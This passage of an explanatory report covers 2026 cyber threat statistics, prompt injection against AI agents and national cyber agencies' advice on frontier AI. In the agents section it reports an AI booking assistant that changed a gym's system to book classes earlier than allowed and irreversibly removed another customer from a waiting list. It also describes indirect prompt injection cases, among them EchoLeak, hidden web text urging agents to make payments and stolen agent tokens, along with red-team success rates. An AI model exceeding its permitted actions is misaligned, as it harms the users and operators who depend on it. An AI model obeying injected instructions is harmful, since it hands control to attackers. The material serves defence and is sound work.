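The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) sent more than 4,400 notifications in 2025–26 to warn organisations that may be under attack or at risk, almost 80% more than a year earlier, according to *ASD releases seventh annual Cyber Threat Report 2025-26*. The number can rise because there are more threats, but also because ASD has more staff, better intelligence or a new policy on sharing it.

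All three may have played a part. Martin reports that more than 1,100 of the warnings drew on secret intelligence that ASD had cleared for release. About half of the 4,400 were individual notifications, and the rest were collective ones sent to more than 2,100 organisations. In May, for example, ASD sent one alert about flaws in cPanel, a program for managing websites, to 340 organisations. A single flaw in one product can therefore add hundreds of notifications to the total.

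ASD may also have changed how it counts notifications. An increase of almost 80% to 4,400 implies about 2,450 the year before, but ASD's previous report gave just over 1,700, according to Greatest Good's *Australian Government's Annual Cyber Threat Report*. Compared with that figure, the increase would be nearly 160%. The two earlier totals may differ because ASD revised its count to include collective notifications.

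Warnings also affect how many incidents are discovered. The cPanel alert led to more than 60 incidents being confirmed, and ASD's notifications helped victims identify more than 360 over the year. If the number of incidents found this way grew in line with notifications, it would have been about 200 the year before. Better detection would then account for around 160 of the 271 additional incidents, or nearly 60%.

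This is only an illustration, because the earlier number is a guess and some of those incidents might have surfaced anyway. Warnings can also reduce the total. In August 2025 ASD identified around 40 organisations that might be vulnerable to the ransomware group Akira, which was using a known flaw in SonicWall devices. ASD said the attacks declined after it published an alert.

### The UK and New Zealand

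Each NCSC review covers a year from September to August (NCSC, 2026). The latest figures are in The Next Web's *UK cyber agency warns of AI-powered ransomware on infrastructure by 2028* (2026). The figures for the two earlier years come from Infosecurity Magazine's *UK* (2025) and TechRadar's *UK is being hit by more cyberattacks than ever before, NCSC warns*.

| Year to August | Reports received | Incidents needing the agency's support | Nationally significant |
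|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1,957 | 430 | 89 |
| 2025 | 1,727 | 429 | 204 |
| 2026 | 1,831 | 337 | 80 |

In the latest year, reports rose by 6%, but incidents needing support fell by 21% and nationally significant incidents by 61%. If the 2025 peak had begun a steady rise driven by AI, the numbers should have kept rising as models improved.

However, the figure of 80 conflicts with what the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, said during the year. In April 2026 he said that the UK was handling four nationally significant incidents a week and that the rate had been fairly steady since October, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026). At that rate, there would have been about 100 incidents in those months alone. The agency may have tightened its definition, or Horne may have counted differently. Until the agency explains the difference, the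 fall from 204 to 80 is weak evidence that serious attacks became less common.

A widely reported figure for attacks on UK critical infrastructure has a similar problem, because two reports of the same speech disagree about the period it covers. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* (2026) reported 200 incidents between January and May. Telecompaper's *NCSC warns hostile states are increasing attacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) gave the period as the 12 months to May, and linked about 75% of the incidents to hostile states. The longer period is more plausible, because 200 incidents every five months would be 480 a year on infrastructure alone, and the NCSC gave support in only 337 incidents across the whole country in the year to August.

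The harm from cyber attacks can rise even when the number of incidents falls, as happened in New Zealand in early 2026. NCSC New Zealand's *Quarter One sees significant cyber incidents* (2026) reports that the agency gave specialist support in 77 incidents in the first quarter, down from 90 in the previous quarter. Three of the 77 were "highly significant", the first at that level since 2021–22, and reported financial losses rose by 76% to $5.6 million. Losses of $10,000 or more made up 97% of that total, so a few bad cases can change it a great deal. In the UK, The Next Web reports that a single 2025 attack cost the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover about £196 million directly.

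The UK NCSC expects cyberattacks to increase. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported on 3 November that officials pointed to the surge in newly discovered vulnerabilities as a sign of this, although experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. The agency also said that month that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. This doesn't necessarily contradict what the experts saw, because existing attackers may have started using AI. The British and Australian statistics can't test the agency's claim, because both reporting years ended before September.

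### Why AI use is hard to see in an incident

Suppose ransomware hits a freight company. An investigator finds from its records that someone logged in with a stolen password at two in the morning, scanned the network with a common tool and copied the customer files. An AI model might have written the phishing message that captured the password, run the scan and picked out the files, or the attackers might have done everything without AI. The records could look the same either way, because models mostly use the same tools as people.

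The model's developer, by contrast, can read the prompts unless the gang runs its own copy of an open-weight model, but it may not know whether the break-in worked or whether the company was real. Researchers have usually seen both how an attacker used AI and what the attack achieved only when the attacker was careless, as in Amazon's case.

Investigators can look for indirect signs of AI use, such as very fast decisions, odd comments in code or invented facts. None of these is decisive. Scripts are also fast, and an attacker can delete the comments. Many programmers now write code with AI, so AI-written code in malicious software may show only that its author follows common practice. Investigators will miss most AI use if they require proof, but if they count every hint, they will include cases where AI made no difference.

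Official statistics on attack methods aren't much help in measuring AI's effect either. The UK NCSC found that 88% of incidents at large organisations began with an attack on an internet-facing program, phishing, a misused account or an exploited remote service, according to The Next Web. Attackers used all four methods before AI. An attack made with a model's help goes into the same category as one made without it, so AI could transform how attackers work while the share of incidents in each category barely changes.

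Some AI incidents may involve no attacker. In September 2026 Australia's prime minister said that in June an OpenAI agent had gained access to private files on a government Medicare statistics portal, though security researchers questioned his description. Counting accidents like this together with deliberate attacks would give a poor measure of how criminals and spies are using AI.

### What record would settle the matter?

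Researchers could find out whether attacks are increasing by following a random sample of organisations for several years. They would use the same definition of a break-in throughout and regularly check the networks of organisations that had reported none. This would remove most of the uncertainty about reporting. Decoy systems kept the same from year to year would help to measure attempted attacks separately, because the number recorded on them doesn't depend on victims' willingness to report.

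For each break-in, investigators would record how the attacker got in, how long each stage took and what the damage cost. They would also record whether AI use was confirmed, probable or unknown, and on what evidence. Developers could confidentially compare the targets named in suspicious prompts with the list of victims. This would link prompts to break-ins for many attacks, though not for those that used open-weight models.

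Even a perfect count of AI-assisted attacks would not show how many happened because of AI. For that, researchers need a comparison. One option is to follow criminal groups that start using AI alongside similar groups that don't:

effect of AI = (change in victims of groups that adopt AI) − (change in victims of groups that don't)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each group adopting AI goes from 10 victims a month to 18, while each of the others goes from 10 to 13. AI would then account for five of the eight extra victims a month, since groups without it also gained three. This method may overstate AI's effect, because ambitious groups may be more likely to adopt AI and would have grown faster anyway.

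Account bans could provide a better test. When a developer closes a group's accounts, researchers could check whether the group's number of victims falls over the following weeks, compared with groups whose accounts stayed open. If the group switched to another model within days, the number would hardly change, and researchers would learn that banning accounts does little to protect victims.

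## Do AI systems give attackers new ways in?

The gang could also attack an AI system that the freight company has installed. If the company connects an assistant to its email, files and booking system, anyone whose text the assistant reads may be able to influence what it does. The best models of late 2026 resist this much better than older ones, but not reliably. In a Google DeepMind test published in November, even the most resistant of seven models carried out planted instructions in 34 of 100 scenarios when the attacker could keep trying.

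### What makes an assistant worth attacking

An assistant that only answers general questions can do little damage. Suppose the freight company's assistant reads customers' emails, looks up their records, changes bookings and sends replies. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. This assistant has all three, so an attacker could email it instructions to collect other customers' records and send them back.

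Removing any one of the three would make theft much harder. For example, the company could let the assistant reply only to the address on the booking. But that would not prevent sabotage, because an attacker can cancel or redirect a shipment without receiving any data.

Many organisations are taking on this exposure. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 62% of organisations were experimenting with AI agents.

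### Direct and indirect prompt injection

In a direct prompt injection, the attacker talks to the AI system. A customer might try to get the assistant in the freight company's chat window to reveal someone else's booking. In an indirect injection, the attacker puts instructions in something the system will read later, such as an email, a document or a web page. A job applicant could hide an instruction in a CV to make a recruiter's AI system approve the application. Indirect injection is usually more dangerous because the attacker doesn't need access to the system and its user may not notice anything.

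EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, could have let an attacker obtain private information without the victim clicking on anything. Copilot can search a company's email and files. An attacker could have sent an employee an email containing hidden instructions. If the employee later asked Copilot a question that led it to retrieve that email, Copilot could have leaked the information. The security firm Aim Security revealed the flaw in June 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers and said that no customers had been affected.

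Researchers keep finding similar problems. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that four teams had compromised AI agents in ten days, including Claude for Chrome, which works in a web browser. Criminals have started trying to exploit agents too. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to push AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for this purpose. Both reports are evidence of attempts, but not that any agent has made a payment.

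### Tools, plug-ins and stolen credentials

An assistant usually acts through other programs, such as a calendar or a payment service. The model receives their replies as text, so a compromised program can inject instructions just as an email can. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, describes a hypothetical case. A company adds another firm's scheduling tool to its customer service agent and checks the tool's permissions only at start-up. An attacker who takes over the tool can then use the agent to reach customer accounts, and from there the agents that handle billing and refunds.

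Companies also download models, plug-ins and software packages made by others. An attacker can publish a malicious plug-in under a name that resembles a trusted one, or corrupt the data used to train a model. Corrupted training may be harder to spot than malicious code, because nobody can read a model's parameters the way a programmer reads a program. Some agents fetch new packages while they work, so people have little opportunity to check them first.

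Attackers who steal an agent's credentials can use its access without deceiving the model. Agents log in to other services with secret keys or tokens, and a service may treat anyone who holds one as the agent. In August 2025 attackers used stolen tokens from Drift, an AI chat product made by Salesloft, to copy records from its customers' Salesforce databases. Google estimated that this might have affected more than 700 organisations. The attackers searched the records for passwords and keys to other systems. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens, but customers also had to replace any credentials in the stolen records.

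### How often injected instructions work

The security company Gray Swan ran a large public test, in the form of a competition, with AISI, its US counterpart and several AI developers. Dziemian and colleagues report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the model took a harmful action and also hid it from the user. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attackers still succeeded against Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios.

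Dziemian and colleagues call these rates an upper bound because participants knew more than a real attacker would. They could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. But the rates also average over many weak attempts, and a skilled attacker might do better. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in another Gray Swan test, "very strong" attacks succeeded against the same model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100.

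If every attempt had the same independent chance of success p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p at 4.7%, the formula gives 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. The measured rate for 100 attempts was far lower, at 63%, so the model must be much more vulnerable in some situations than in others. For example, a model that was immune in 37% of situations and failed 7.5% of the time in the rest would produce almost exactly the measured rates. A company would then learn little from counting the attacks its assistant had resisted, unless it knew which kind of situation the assistant was in.

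The risk also depends on the agent's task. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without additional safeguards and 57.1% with them.

The most demanding recent test used an AI model as the attacker and gave it up to 320 attempts in each of 100 invented scenarios (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*). The attacker had to make the target model use a tool unrelated to the user's request. The table shows results against the strongest attacker, Gemini 4 Argon.

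| Target model | Scenarios resisted after 150 attempts | Scenarios resisted after all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (open-weight) | 1% | 1% |

These numbers cannot be used to predict how often attacks on real products would succeed, because the researchers switched off the defences that Google puts around its Gemini models. They also chose actions that were mostly harmless, so a model could not block the attacks by detecting dangerous actions. In a separate test with Google's defences on, a weaker attacker succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in six of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts. The two tests differ in too many ways to show how much of the improvement came from the defences.

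The table doesn't show that Gemini 4 Argon is the most resistant model available, because Kurakin and colleagues, who work for Google DeepMind, did not test models from Anthropic or OpenAI. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes the model as its most robust to date on an outside benchmark of indirect injection. Gray Swan's latest challenge may give a better idea of the risk to customers, because it offers rewards for attacks on agents as companies deploy them, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

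### Does greater capability help or hurt?

More capable models tend to resist injection slightly better, but the link is weak. Dziemian and colleagues found a correlation of −0.31 between a model's score on a hard science test and attackers' success rate. With only 13 models, that could easily be due to chance. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found a similar correlation of −0.28 across 19 models, some of them old or small, with attackers' success rates ranging from 3.2% to 41.9%.

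Training seems to matter more than general ability in how well a model resists attacks. Kimi K3 can sometimes take over a simulated corporate network, yet it resisted almost none of Google DeepMind's attacks. Among models from the same company, the more capable ones usually resist better. In the Gray Swan competition, attackers succeeded 1.3% of the time against the smallest Claude model, 1.0% against the middle one and 0.5% against the largest.

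Greater capability also helps the attacker. When Kurakin and colleagues attacked Gemini 4 Argon with each of three weaker Gemini models, it resisted for 150 attempts in all 100 scenarios. When the attacker was another copy of Gemini 4 Argon, it resisted in only 87. An unchanged product that passes its tests this year could therefore fail next year against a more capable attacking model.

Even if a model learns to ignore commands in a document, it still has to use the document's facts, so attackers can mislead it with false information. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested models that prepared compliance documents from supplied files. Planted text misled Claude Sonnet 5 in 10.7% of trials on average, GPT-4o in 55.8% and three small open-weight models in more than 83%. Sonnet 5 never followed instructions to override its task and leaked data only 2% of the time. Most of its failures probably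 came from false information, which misled GPT-4o in every trial.

### Why agencies want to contain the problem

Security experts have largely solved SQL injection, an older problem that looks similar. An attacker types database commands into a form on a website, and the database runs them. Programmers prevent this by telling the database which parts of a request are commands and which are data. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK NCSC, argues that this remedy may never work fully for language models. A model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and predicts what comes next, so it has no firm boundary between the two to enforce.

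Developers can reduce the risk by training a model to give less weight to instructions in documents, marking untrusted text or filtering out suspicious content. On a set of cases where attacks usually worked, Nguyen and colleagues cut the success rate from 58.2% to 14.3% by giving models firmer instructions, though some models then performed worse on ordinary tasks. With separate filtering models, attacks still succeeded about 44% of the time. Filters that look for known phrases are especially weak because an attacker can keep rewording the same instruction.

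David C therefore recommends designing each system on the assumption that someone will eventually deceive the model. Ordinary software should limit what the model can do, whatever it has read. One rule is to give a model no more power than the person whose text it is processing. If a stranger emails the freight company, the assistant could quote a price, but the booking program would not show it another customer's records.

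The joint guidance takes the same approach. It says input checks can "partially mitigate" many risks, and tells organisations to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. This is a sensible response to the test results. A company can tolerate attackers succeeding in only 1% of attempts if the worst outcome is a misleading price quote, but not if it is a stolen customer database.

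### What the agencies advise about agents

The six agencies say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access. Each agent should have its own identity, the fewest permissions it needs and credentials that expire when the job is done. Organisations should also keep a list of approved tools and versions and prevent agents from changing their own permissions.

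A person should approve actions that could be harmful or hard to reverse, and the system's designers, not the agent, should decide which actions those are. If the freight company's assistant makes 300 changes a day and each takes a minute to review, approving them all would take five hours a day. If only 5% need approval, such as those sending goods to a new address, reviewing them would take 15 minutes. The reviewer should see the actual change and not just the assistant's description of it, since a successful injection can also make the description misleading.

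The agencies recommend logging what an agent reads, decides and does, and keeping the logs where it can't alter them. They acknowledge that the logs can be huge and repetitive. Failed actions may be the most useful entries, because attackers often need several attempts. An alert after the first few failures could help defenders stop an attack before it succeeds. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also advised organisations to make sure they can interrupt an agent and reverse its actions.

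Finally, the agencies suggest introducing agents gradually. The freight company could first let its assistant draft replies for staff to send, then let it make small changes to bookings. If something goes wrong, the company could withdraw a permission.

These limits are useful even when nobody is attacking. In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to a report about an AI assistant a customer had asked to book gym classes. The assistant changed the booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. A booking system with tighter permissions would have refused both changes, whether the agent was acting on its own or on an attacker's instructions.

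The main objection to this advice is that it rules out many of the tasks companies want agents to do. An assistant that can't see customer records or change bookings would save the freight company little work. Many companies will probably accept more risk than the agencies recommend. Restrictions on particular actions may be more useful to them than the general advice to avoid sensitive tasks.

### Suppliers under foreign control

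A company that limits what its AI assistant can do still depends on the model's supplier. On 5 August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate and the Australian Institute of Company Directors advised boards to assess this risk, including the "foreign ownership, control and influence" of AI providers. For example, a foreign government might demand access to customers' data or restrict who can use a model, as the United States did with Anthropic's Mythos-class models in June.

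Boards may identify this risk but be unable to do much about it. As iTnews points out, nearly all leading developers are in the United States, and China is the only other country with several competitive ones. France's Mistral is among the few credible independent alternatives, but it is still a foreign supplier for an Australian company.

A company could run an open-weight model on its own computers so that no supplier could switch it off. But the three open-weight models that Kurakin and colleagues tested, all Chinese, had almost no resistance to prompt injection. Avoiding the risk of a shutoff could therefore increase the risk from prompt injection, especially if the assistant reads email from strangers.

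The advice asks boards to assess their dependence, which is more realistic than asking them to end it. ASD's guidance on using AI for cyber defence also recommends checking what fallback a vendor offers, according to dig.watch's *Australia’s ASD outlines AI opportunities and risks in cyber defence*. The freight company could choose software that works with more than one model and make sure its staff can still take bookings if the assistant stops working.

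## What do the Australian Signals Directorate and its counterparts advise?

National cyber agencies have mostly responded to frontier AI by asking organisations to carry out familiar security measures much faster. The best-known framework from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) gives organisations two days to patch the most dangerous flaws in their online services. In April 2026, ASD told them to get into the habit of patching every day and to consider installing every patch, however minor the flaw. Other agencies broadly agree, though some place more emphasis on deciding which flaws to fix first.

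### How ASD's advice changed in 2026

Since 2017 ASD has based much of its advice on the Essential Eight, eight security practices that include patching, strong login checks and limits on administrators' accounts. ASD's *Essential Eight maturity model and ISM mapping* (2025) sets the two-day limit for patching a flaw in an online service when the vendor rates the flaw critical or a working exploit already exists. ASD (2025) explained that it put more emphasis on urgent patching in November 2023, after assessing how long attackers took, on average, to exploit a flaw. ASD was therefore already moving towards shorter deadlines in response to attackers before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

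| Date in 2026 | Document | Main addition |
|---|---|---|
| 9 April | Notice on frontier models | Patch every day and consider patching flaws of all severities |
| 30 April (ASD later dated it 8 May) | Update on what the models can do | Good basic security is necessary but not enough |
| 6 July | Actions for government, critical infrastructure and large enterprises | Boards should accept more brief outages |
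| 13 July | Note on harnesses | Defenders can get strong results without the strongest models |
| 5 August | Guidance for company directors | Questions for boards, and patching deadlines based on risk |
| 15 October | ASD Essentials | A successor to the Essential Eight |

The recommended measures have changed little, and the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) called its advice "largely unchanged" in its note on harnesses. The bigger change is that senior leaders are now expected to act. The April notice mostly covered work for IT staff and software developers. By July, ASD wanted every large organisation to make a named executive accountable for AI risks, and the organisation's leaders to provide enough people and money to deal with them.

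On 9 April, ASD suggested that software developers use frontier models to check their code. Three weeks later, it widened its advice to organisations in general, writing that they needed to consider how AI could help protect their systems.

ASD wrote the Essentials for government bodies, critical infrastructure and large organisations. The first three chapters cover ordinary business IT, operational technology (the computers that run physical equipment) and organisations that work entirely in the cloud. Information Age's *ASD overhauls Essential Eight with new cyber framework* (2026) reports that the new framework describes outcomes to achieve rather than a fixed set of controls. An organisation can rate different parts of its business separately, so a large freight firm could hold its payment system to a higher standard than its canteen menu screen.

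ASD intends to retire the Essential Eight within two years, according to iTnews' *ASD to retire Essential Eight cyber security framework within next two years*. For now ASD maintains both frameworks, and organisations required to follow the Essential Eight must keep doing so until their regulators change the rules.

### What each measure does to an attack

Each of ASD's main measures would get in the gang's way at a particular stage of its attack on the freight company.

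Attackers can't easily exploit a service they can't reach, so ASD wants large organisations to list their internet-facing services every day and remove any they don't need. Removing a service protects them even against a zero-day in it. NCSC-NZ's *Frontier AI* (2026), guidance from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, says that limiting exposure to the internet is especially important for administrators' login pages, outdated systems and operational technology. The freight company can't hide its booking page from customers, but it could take its administrators' login page off the public internet.

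Daily patching closes known flaws before attackers use them. ASD gives two reasons to patch minor flaws too. Discoveries may come faster than anyone can rate their severity, and attackers can combine several minor flaws into a serious attack. The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of flaws:

possible pairs = n × (n − 1) ÷ 2

Here n is the number of unpatched flaws. Ten flaws make 45 pairs, and 40 flaws make 780. Suppose one pair in 500 is useful to an attacker. If the pairs are independent, the chance of at least one useful pair is about 9% with ten flaws and 79% with 40. A model could check all 780 pairs against a freight company, which few human attackers would have the patience to do.

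Attackers with a stolen password may not need a software flaw. In August the Australian Signals Directorate recommended using login methods that resist phishing, removing unused accounts, and regularly searching code and shared files for exposed passwords and keys. Exposed credentials were one way AI models got into real companies' systems during tests in 2026.

Segmentation divides a network into parts and controls the connections between them, which makes it harder for an attacker to move around after getting in. If the freight company has 100 machines on one open network, an attacker who takes over one can try to reach the other 99. If the company splits the machines into five equal groups, the attacker can try to reach only 19 others without crossing a barrier. ASD advises separating internet-facing services from one another and from the office network, so that a break-in through the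 booking page doesn't give an attacker direct access to payroll.

Least privilege means giving each account only the access it needs. The booking program has to look up and change bookings, but it doesn't need to delete backups or create administrator accounts. If its account can't do those things, an attacker who takes over the program has to find another way to do them.

Security logs can reveal an intruder, but only if a person or program reads them in time. ASD wants large organisations to collect logs in one place, analyse them promptly and automate some responses, as long as these are "pre-approved, narrowly-scoped, and reversible". For example, software could disconnect the freight company's web server at two on a Saturday morning, while the IT manager is asleep, and she could reconnect it when she woke up if it was a false alarm.

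The last stage of an attack is theft, extortion or disruption. ASD advises organisations to practise restoring their systems from backups, blocking network traffic and resetting every password. With good backups, a company can refuse to pay to unlock its files, but a gang can still publish copies. ASD told operators of essential services to go further and be ready to isolate systems for three months, according to iTnews' *ASD to critical infrastructure ops*.

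Defenders can use AI at several of these stages. ASD suggests using it, under human supervision, to find flaws in an organisation's own code, test its defences and analyse its logs. NCSC-NZ advises running such AI tools in an isolated test environment with few permissions, and warns that an online AI service may send a company's source code to the vendor. It also tells organisations to make sure they can filter out false reports and fix the causes of whole classes of flaws.

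### Why ASD asks boards to accept more outages

An IT manager who installs a patch without testing it may take down the booking page, but one who spends a week testing it leaves the flaw open for that week. If testing would catch any fault in the patch, installing it immediately costs less on average when:

b × D < q × L

Here b is the chance that the patch is faulty, and D is the cost of the resulting outage. q is the extra chance of a break-in during testing, and L is the cost of that break-in.

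Suppose, using invented numbers, that 2% of patches would take the booking page down, each outage costs $5,000, and a break-in costs $500,000. Skipping the test then costs $100 per patch on average. If a week's delay for testing adds a one in 10,000 chance of a break-in, waiting costs $50 on average, so it makes sense to test. If attackers using AI raise that chance to one in 1,000, waiting costs $500 while skipping the test still costs $100, so it is better to install the patch immediately.

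IT managers may still prefer to wait, because people are more likely to notice an outage they cause than a break-in they prevent. ASD therefore asks boards to say in advance that they will accept brief outages from urgent fixes, more frequent maintenance and the occasional bad patch. It also asks them to tolerate less risk from internet-facing services that vendors no longer support. During the PHP2Shell emergency in October, many organisations took websites offline as a precaution, a decision that is easier if directors have already agreed to it.

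Where an outage from a faulty patch could injure someone or stop a power station, D in the formula is so large that testing is usually worth the wait. ASD allows for this by recommending automatic patching only where the risk of a bad patch is acceptably low or staff can easily undo it. It also advises buying from suppliers that release security patches separately from new features, because a smaller change is less likely to break something.

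Automatic updates create another risk, because an attacker who takes over a supplier can send malicious code to all its customers as an update. Customers who install updates fastest would be the first victims. ASD advises customers to choose suppliers that test their patches and deliver them securely, but customers may find it hard to check whether a supplier does so.

### What the Five Eyes agencies agree on

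The Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) share intelligence. On 22 June 2026 their cyber security agencies published *The AI shift in cyber risk*, a statement to business and government leaders. Six agency heads signed it, including two from the United States, who lead the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the cyber security arm of the National Security Agency. The signatories expect frontier models to transform both attack and defence, and warn that "the timeline is not years, it is months".

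The statement recommends exposing fewer systems, patching faster, replacing unsupported systems, controlling access more tightly and preparing for incidents. The agencies acknowledge that "these actions are not new". They set no deadlines, so the statement is more useful for getting directors' attention than for guiding an IT manager's immediate work. It contains no new data. The six signatures show that governments agree, but they aren't independent evidence because the agencies share information.

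The agencies also urged organisations to use AI for defence, which was awkward for the two American signatories. iTnews' *"Must act now" to counter AI-borne cyber attacks, 'Five Eyes' says* reports that shortly before the statement, the US government had started requiring a licence for non-Americans to use Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and that Anthropic withdrew the model entirely. Security experts protested in an open letter that this put defenders at a disadvantage, since attackers had models nearly as capable.

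ASD's note on harnesses partly answers that concern in saying defenders can do well with cheaper models. An advisory from Australia's Department of Home Affairs went further, telling government bodies they could protect themselves without the strongest models, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*.

The UK and New Zealand agencies give much the same advice as ASD. In April, NCSC-NZ's *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* (2026) told leaders to ask how their organisation would cope if it had to patch more often. NI Cyber Security Centre's *How Frontier AI Is Changing Cybersecurity* passes on the UK NCSC's advice to businesses in Northern Ireland. It says AI could greatly improve defence in the future but is helping attackers in the near term.

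### Patch everything, or rank by risk?

The agencies differ most clearly over minor flaws. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre says that "not every vulnerability requires immediate action" and advises organisations to start with internet-facing systems and critical business programs. For open-source components, NCSC-NZ recommends ranking flaws by how much damage they could do, how easy they are to exploit and how accessible the system is.

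ASD's April notice suggested installing all patches regardless of severity, but its later advice is closer to ranking patches by risk. In July it called for rapid patching at all severities only in internet-facing services, and told organisations to use a risk assessment to decide which other computers needed timely patching. In August it told boards to expect patching within "risk-based timeframes", or automatically where that would cause little disruption. NCSC-NZ's *Frontier AI* action sheet uses almost the same words. ASD has not said it changed its mind, and the difference may reflect the audience, since directors set deadlines for patching but don't install patches.

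The UK NCSC's advice falls in between. It tells organisations to start with internet-facing systems, install updates by default and switch on automatic updates, even for devices with built-in computers, according to SQ Magazine.

Organisations can also use CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities to choose which flaws to fix first, because it lists only flaws that attackers have already used. CISA added seven on 13 April 2026 and eight on 20 April, few enough that even a small IT team could check them against its own software, though the list can't protect a flaw's first victims.

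Ranking is useful because staff have limited time and attackers never use the great majority of flaws. But ranking also takes time, and a model may find a use for a flaw that looked harmless. For most organisations the best policy is probably to let software install as many patches as possible automatically and to rank only the rest. Suppose the freight company receives 60 patches a month and each takes the IT manager 20 minutes. Installing them all by hand would take 20 hours. If software installs 50 of them, the other ten take her a little over three hours, and she can start with the booking page.

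### Can small firms follow the advice?

ASD addressed its April notice to small and medium businesses as well as large organisations, but it wrote the July actions and the Essentials for larger organisations. The freight company has no executive committee and nobody to watch its logs at night. Larger firms may struggle too. Information Age cites research by Elastic, which sells security software, that found only 14% of Australian firms said they could respond to AI-driven attacks "at machine speed".

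The flexibility of the Essentials could make things harder for small firms. Prins Ralston, who heads the Australian Computer Society, said the Essential Eight focused on whether an organisation had ticked the box, while the new framework focuses on whether its security works. Ralston thought this was an improvement, but said someone has to judge whether the security works. More than 400 assessors are registered under a government scheme, but they concentrate on government and big business. The society, which publishes Information Age, represents technology professionals and so has an interest in demand for their skills.

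ASD's most practical suggestion for small firms is probably to use cloud services whose provider does the patching. The freight company could replace its obscure booking program with an online service from a large supplier, so the IT manager would no longer have to patch the software. However, an attacker who breaks into the supplier could reach many customers at once, and the company would still have to protect its own passwords.

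The UK government points small firms to Cyber Essentials, a certification scheme that covers basics such as updates, passwords and backups. In an open letter, ministers told business leaders that certification was "neither expensive nor difficult" for most businesses, and that certified organisations were significantly less likely to suffer a damaging incident. But firms that get certified may already be more careful than others, so the difference doesn't show how much the scheme itself helps.

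### Are the fundamentals enough?

The Five Eyes agencies told leaders that success would come from "getting the basics right", acting quickly and making security part of business strategy. ASD, however, wrote in its 30 April update that AI would "require more than getting the fundamentals right". Both also call for using AI in defence, so their positions differ less than these quotes suggest.

There is good evidence that the fundamentals prevent many attacks. The criminal who broke into more than 600 firewalls in early 2026 relied on weak passwords and gave up on well-protected networks. Richard Horne, head of the UK NCSC, said in June that too many significant incidents were still possible "because the fundamentals are not in place", according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. Whitehouse, the NCSC's technology chief, called such measures "essential"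 after AI models broke into real organisations during tests, UK Defence Journal reported.

The evidence that the fundamentals are enough is much weaker. In April, ASD was somewhat reassured by Mythos Preview's trouble with segmented networks, and concluded that existing defences, when organisations set them up properly, "remain an effective friction" against attacks that use AI. The Astra models have since taken over a better-protected network in AISI's tests. Nobody was defending that network, so we can learn little from the result about monitoring and response, which are also part of the fundamentals. But it suggests that barriers alone may only delay the strongest models.

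NCSC-NZ tells organisations to "assume that they will be compromised", because zero-days can be hard to prevent or detect. Prevention still helps, since each barrier that slows an attacker gives defenders more time to notice the intrusion if they are monitoring their systems.

### What the UK NCSC means by "unlikely"

The UK NCSC has published forecasts of how AI will affect cyber attacks, and events are beginning to show how accurate they are. The forecasts use a standard scale, shared by UK intelligence analysts, in which each expression of likelihood stands for a range of probabilities.

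| Expression | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | Up to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10% to 20% |
| Unlikely | 25% to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | 55% to 75% |
| Highly likely | 80% to 90% |
| Almost certain | 95% or more |

The gaps between the ranges are deliberate because analysts can rarely tell 35% from 40%. Some of the expressions are easy to misread. A "realistic possibility" means slightly less likely than not, and an "unlikely" event should still happen about three times in ten.

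A single surprise therefore doesn't show that a forecaster is bad. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, makes this more precise:

score = (p − o)²

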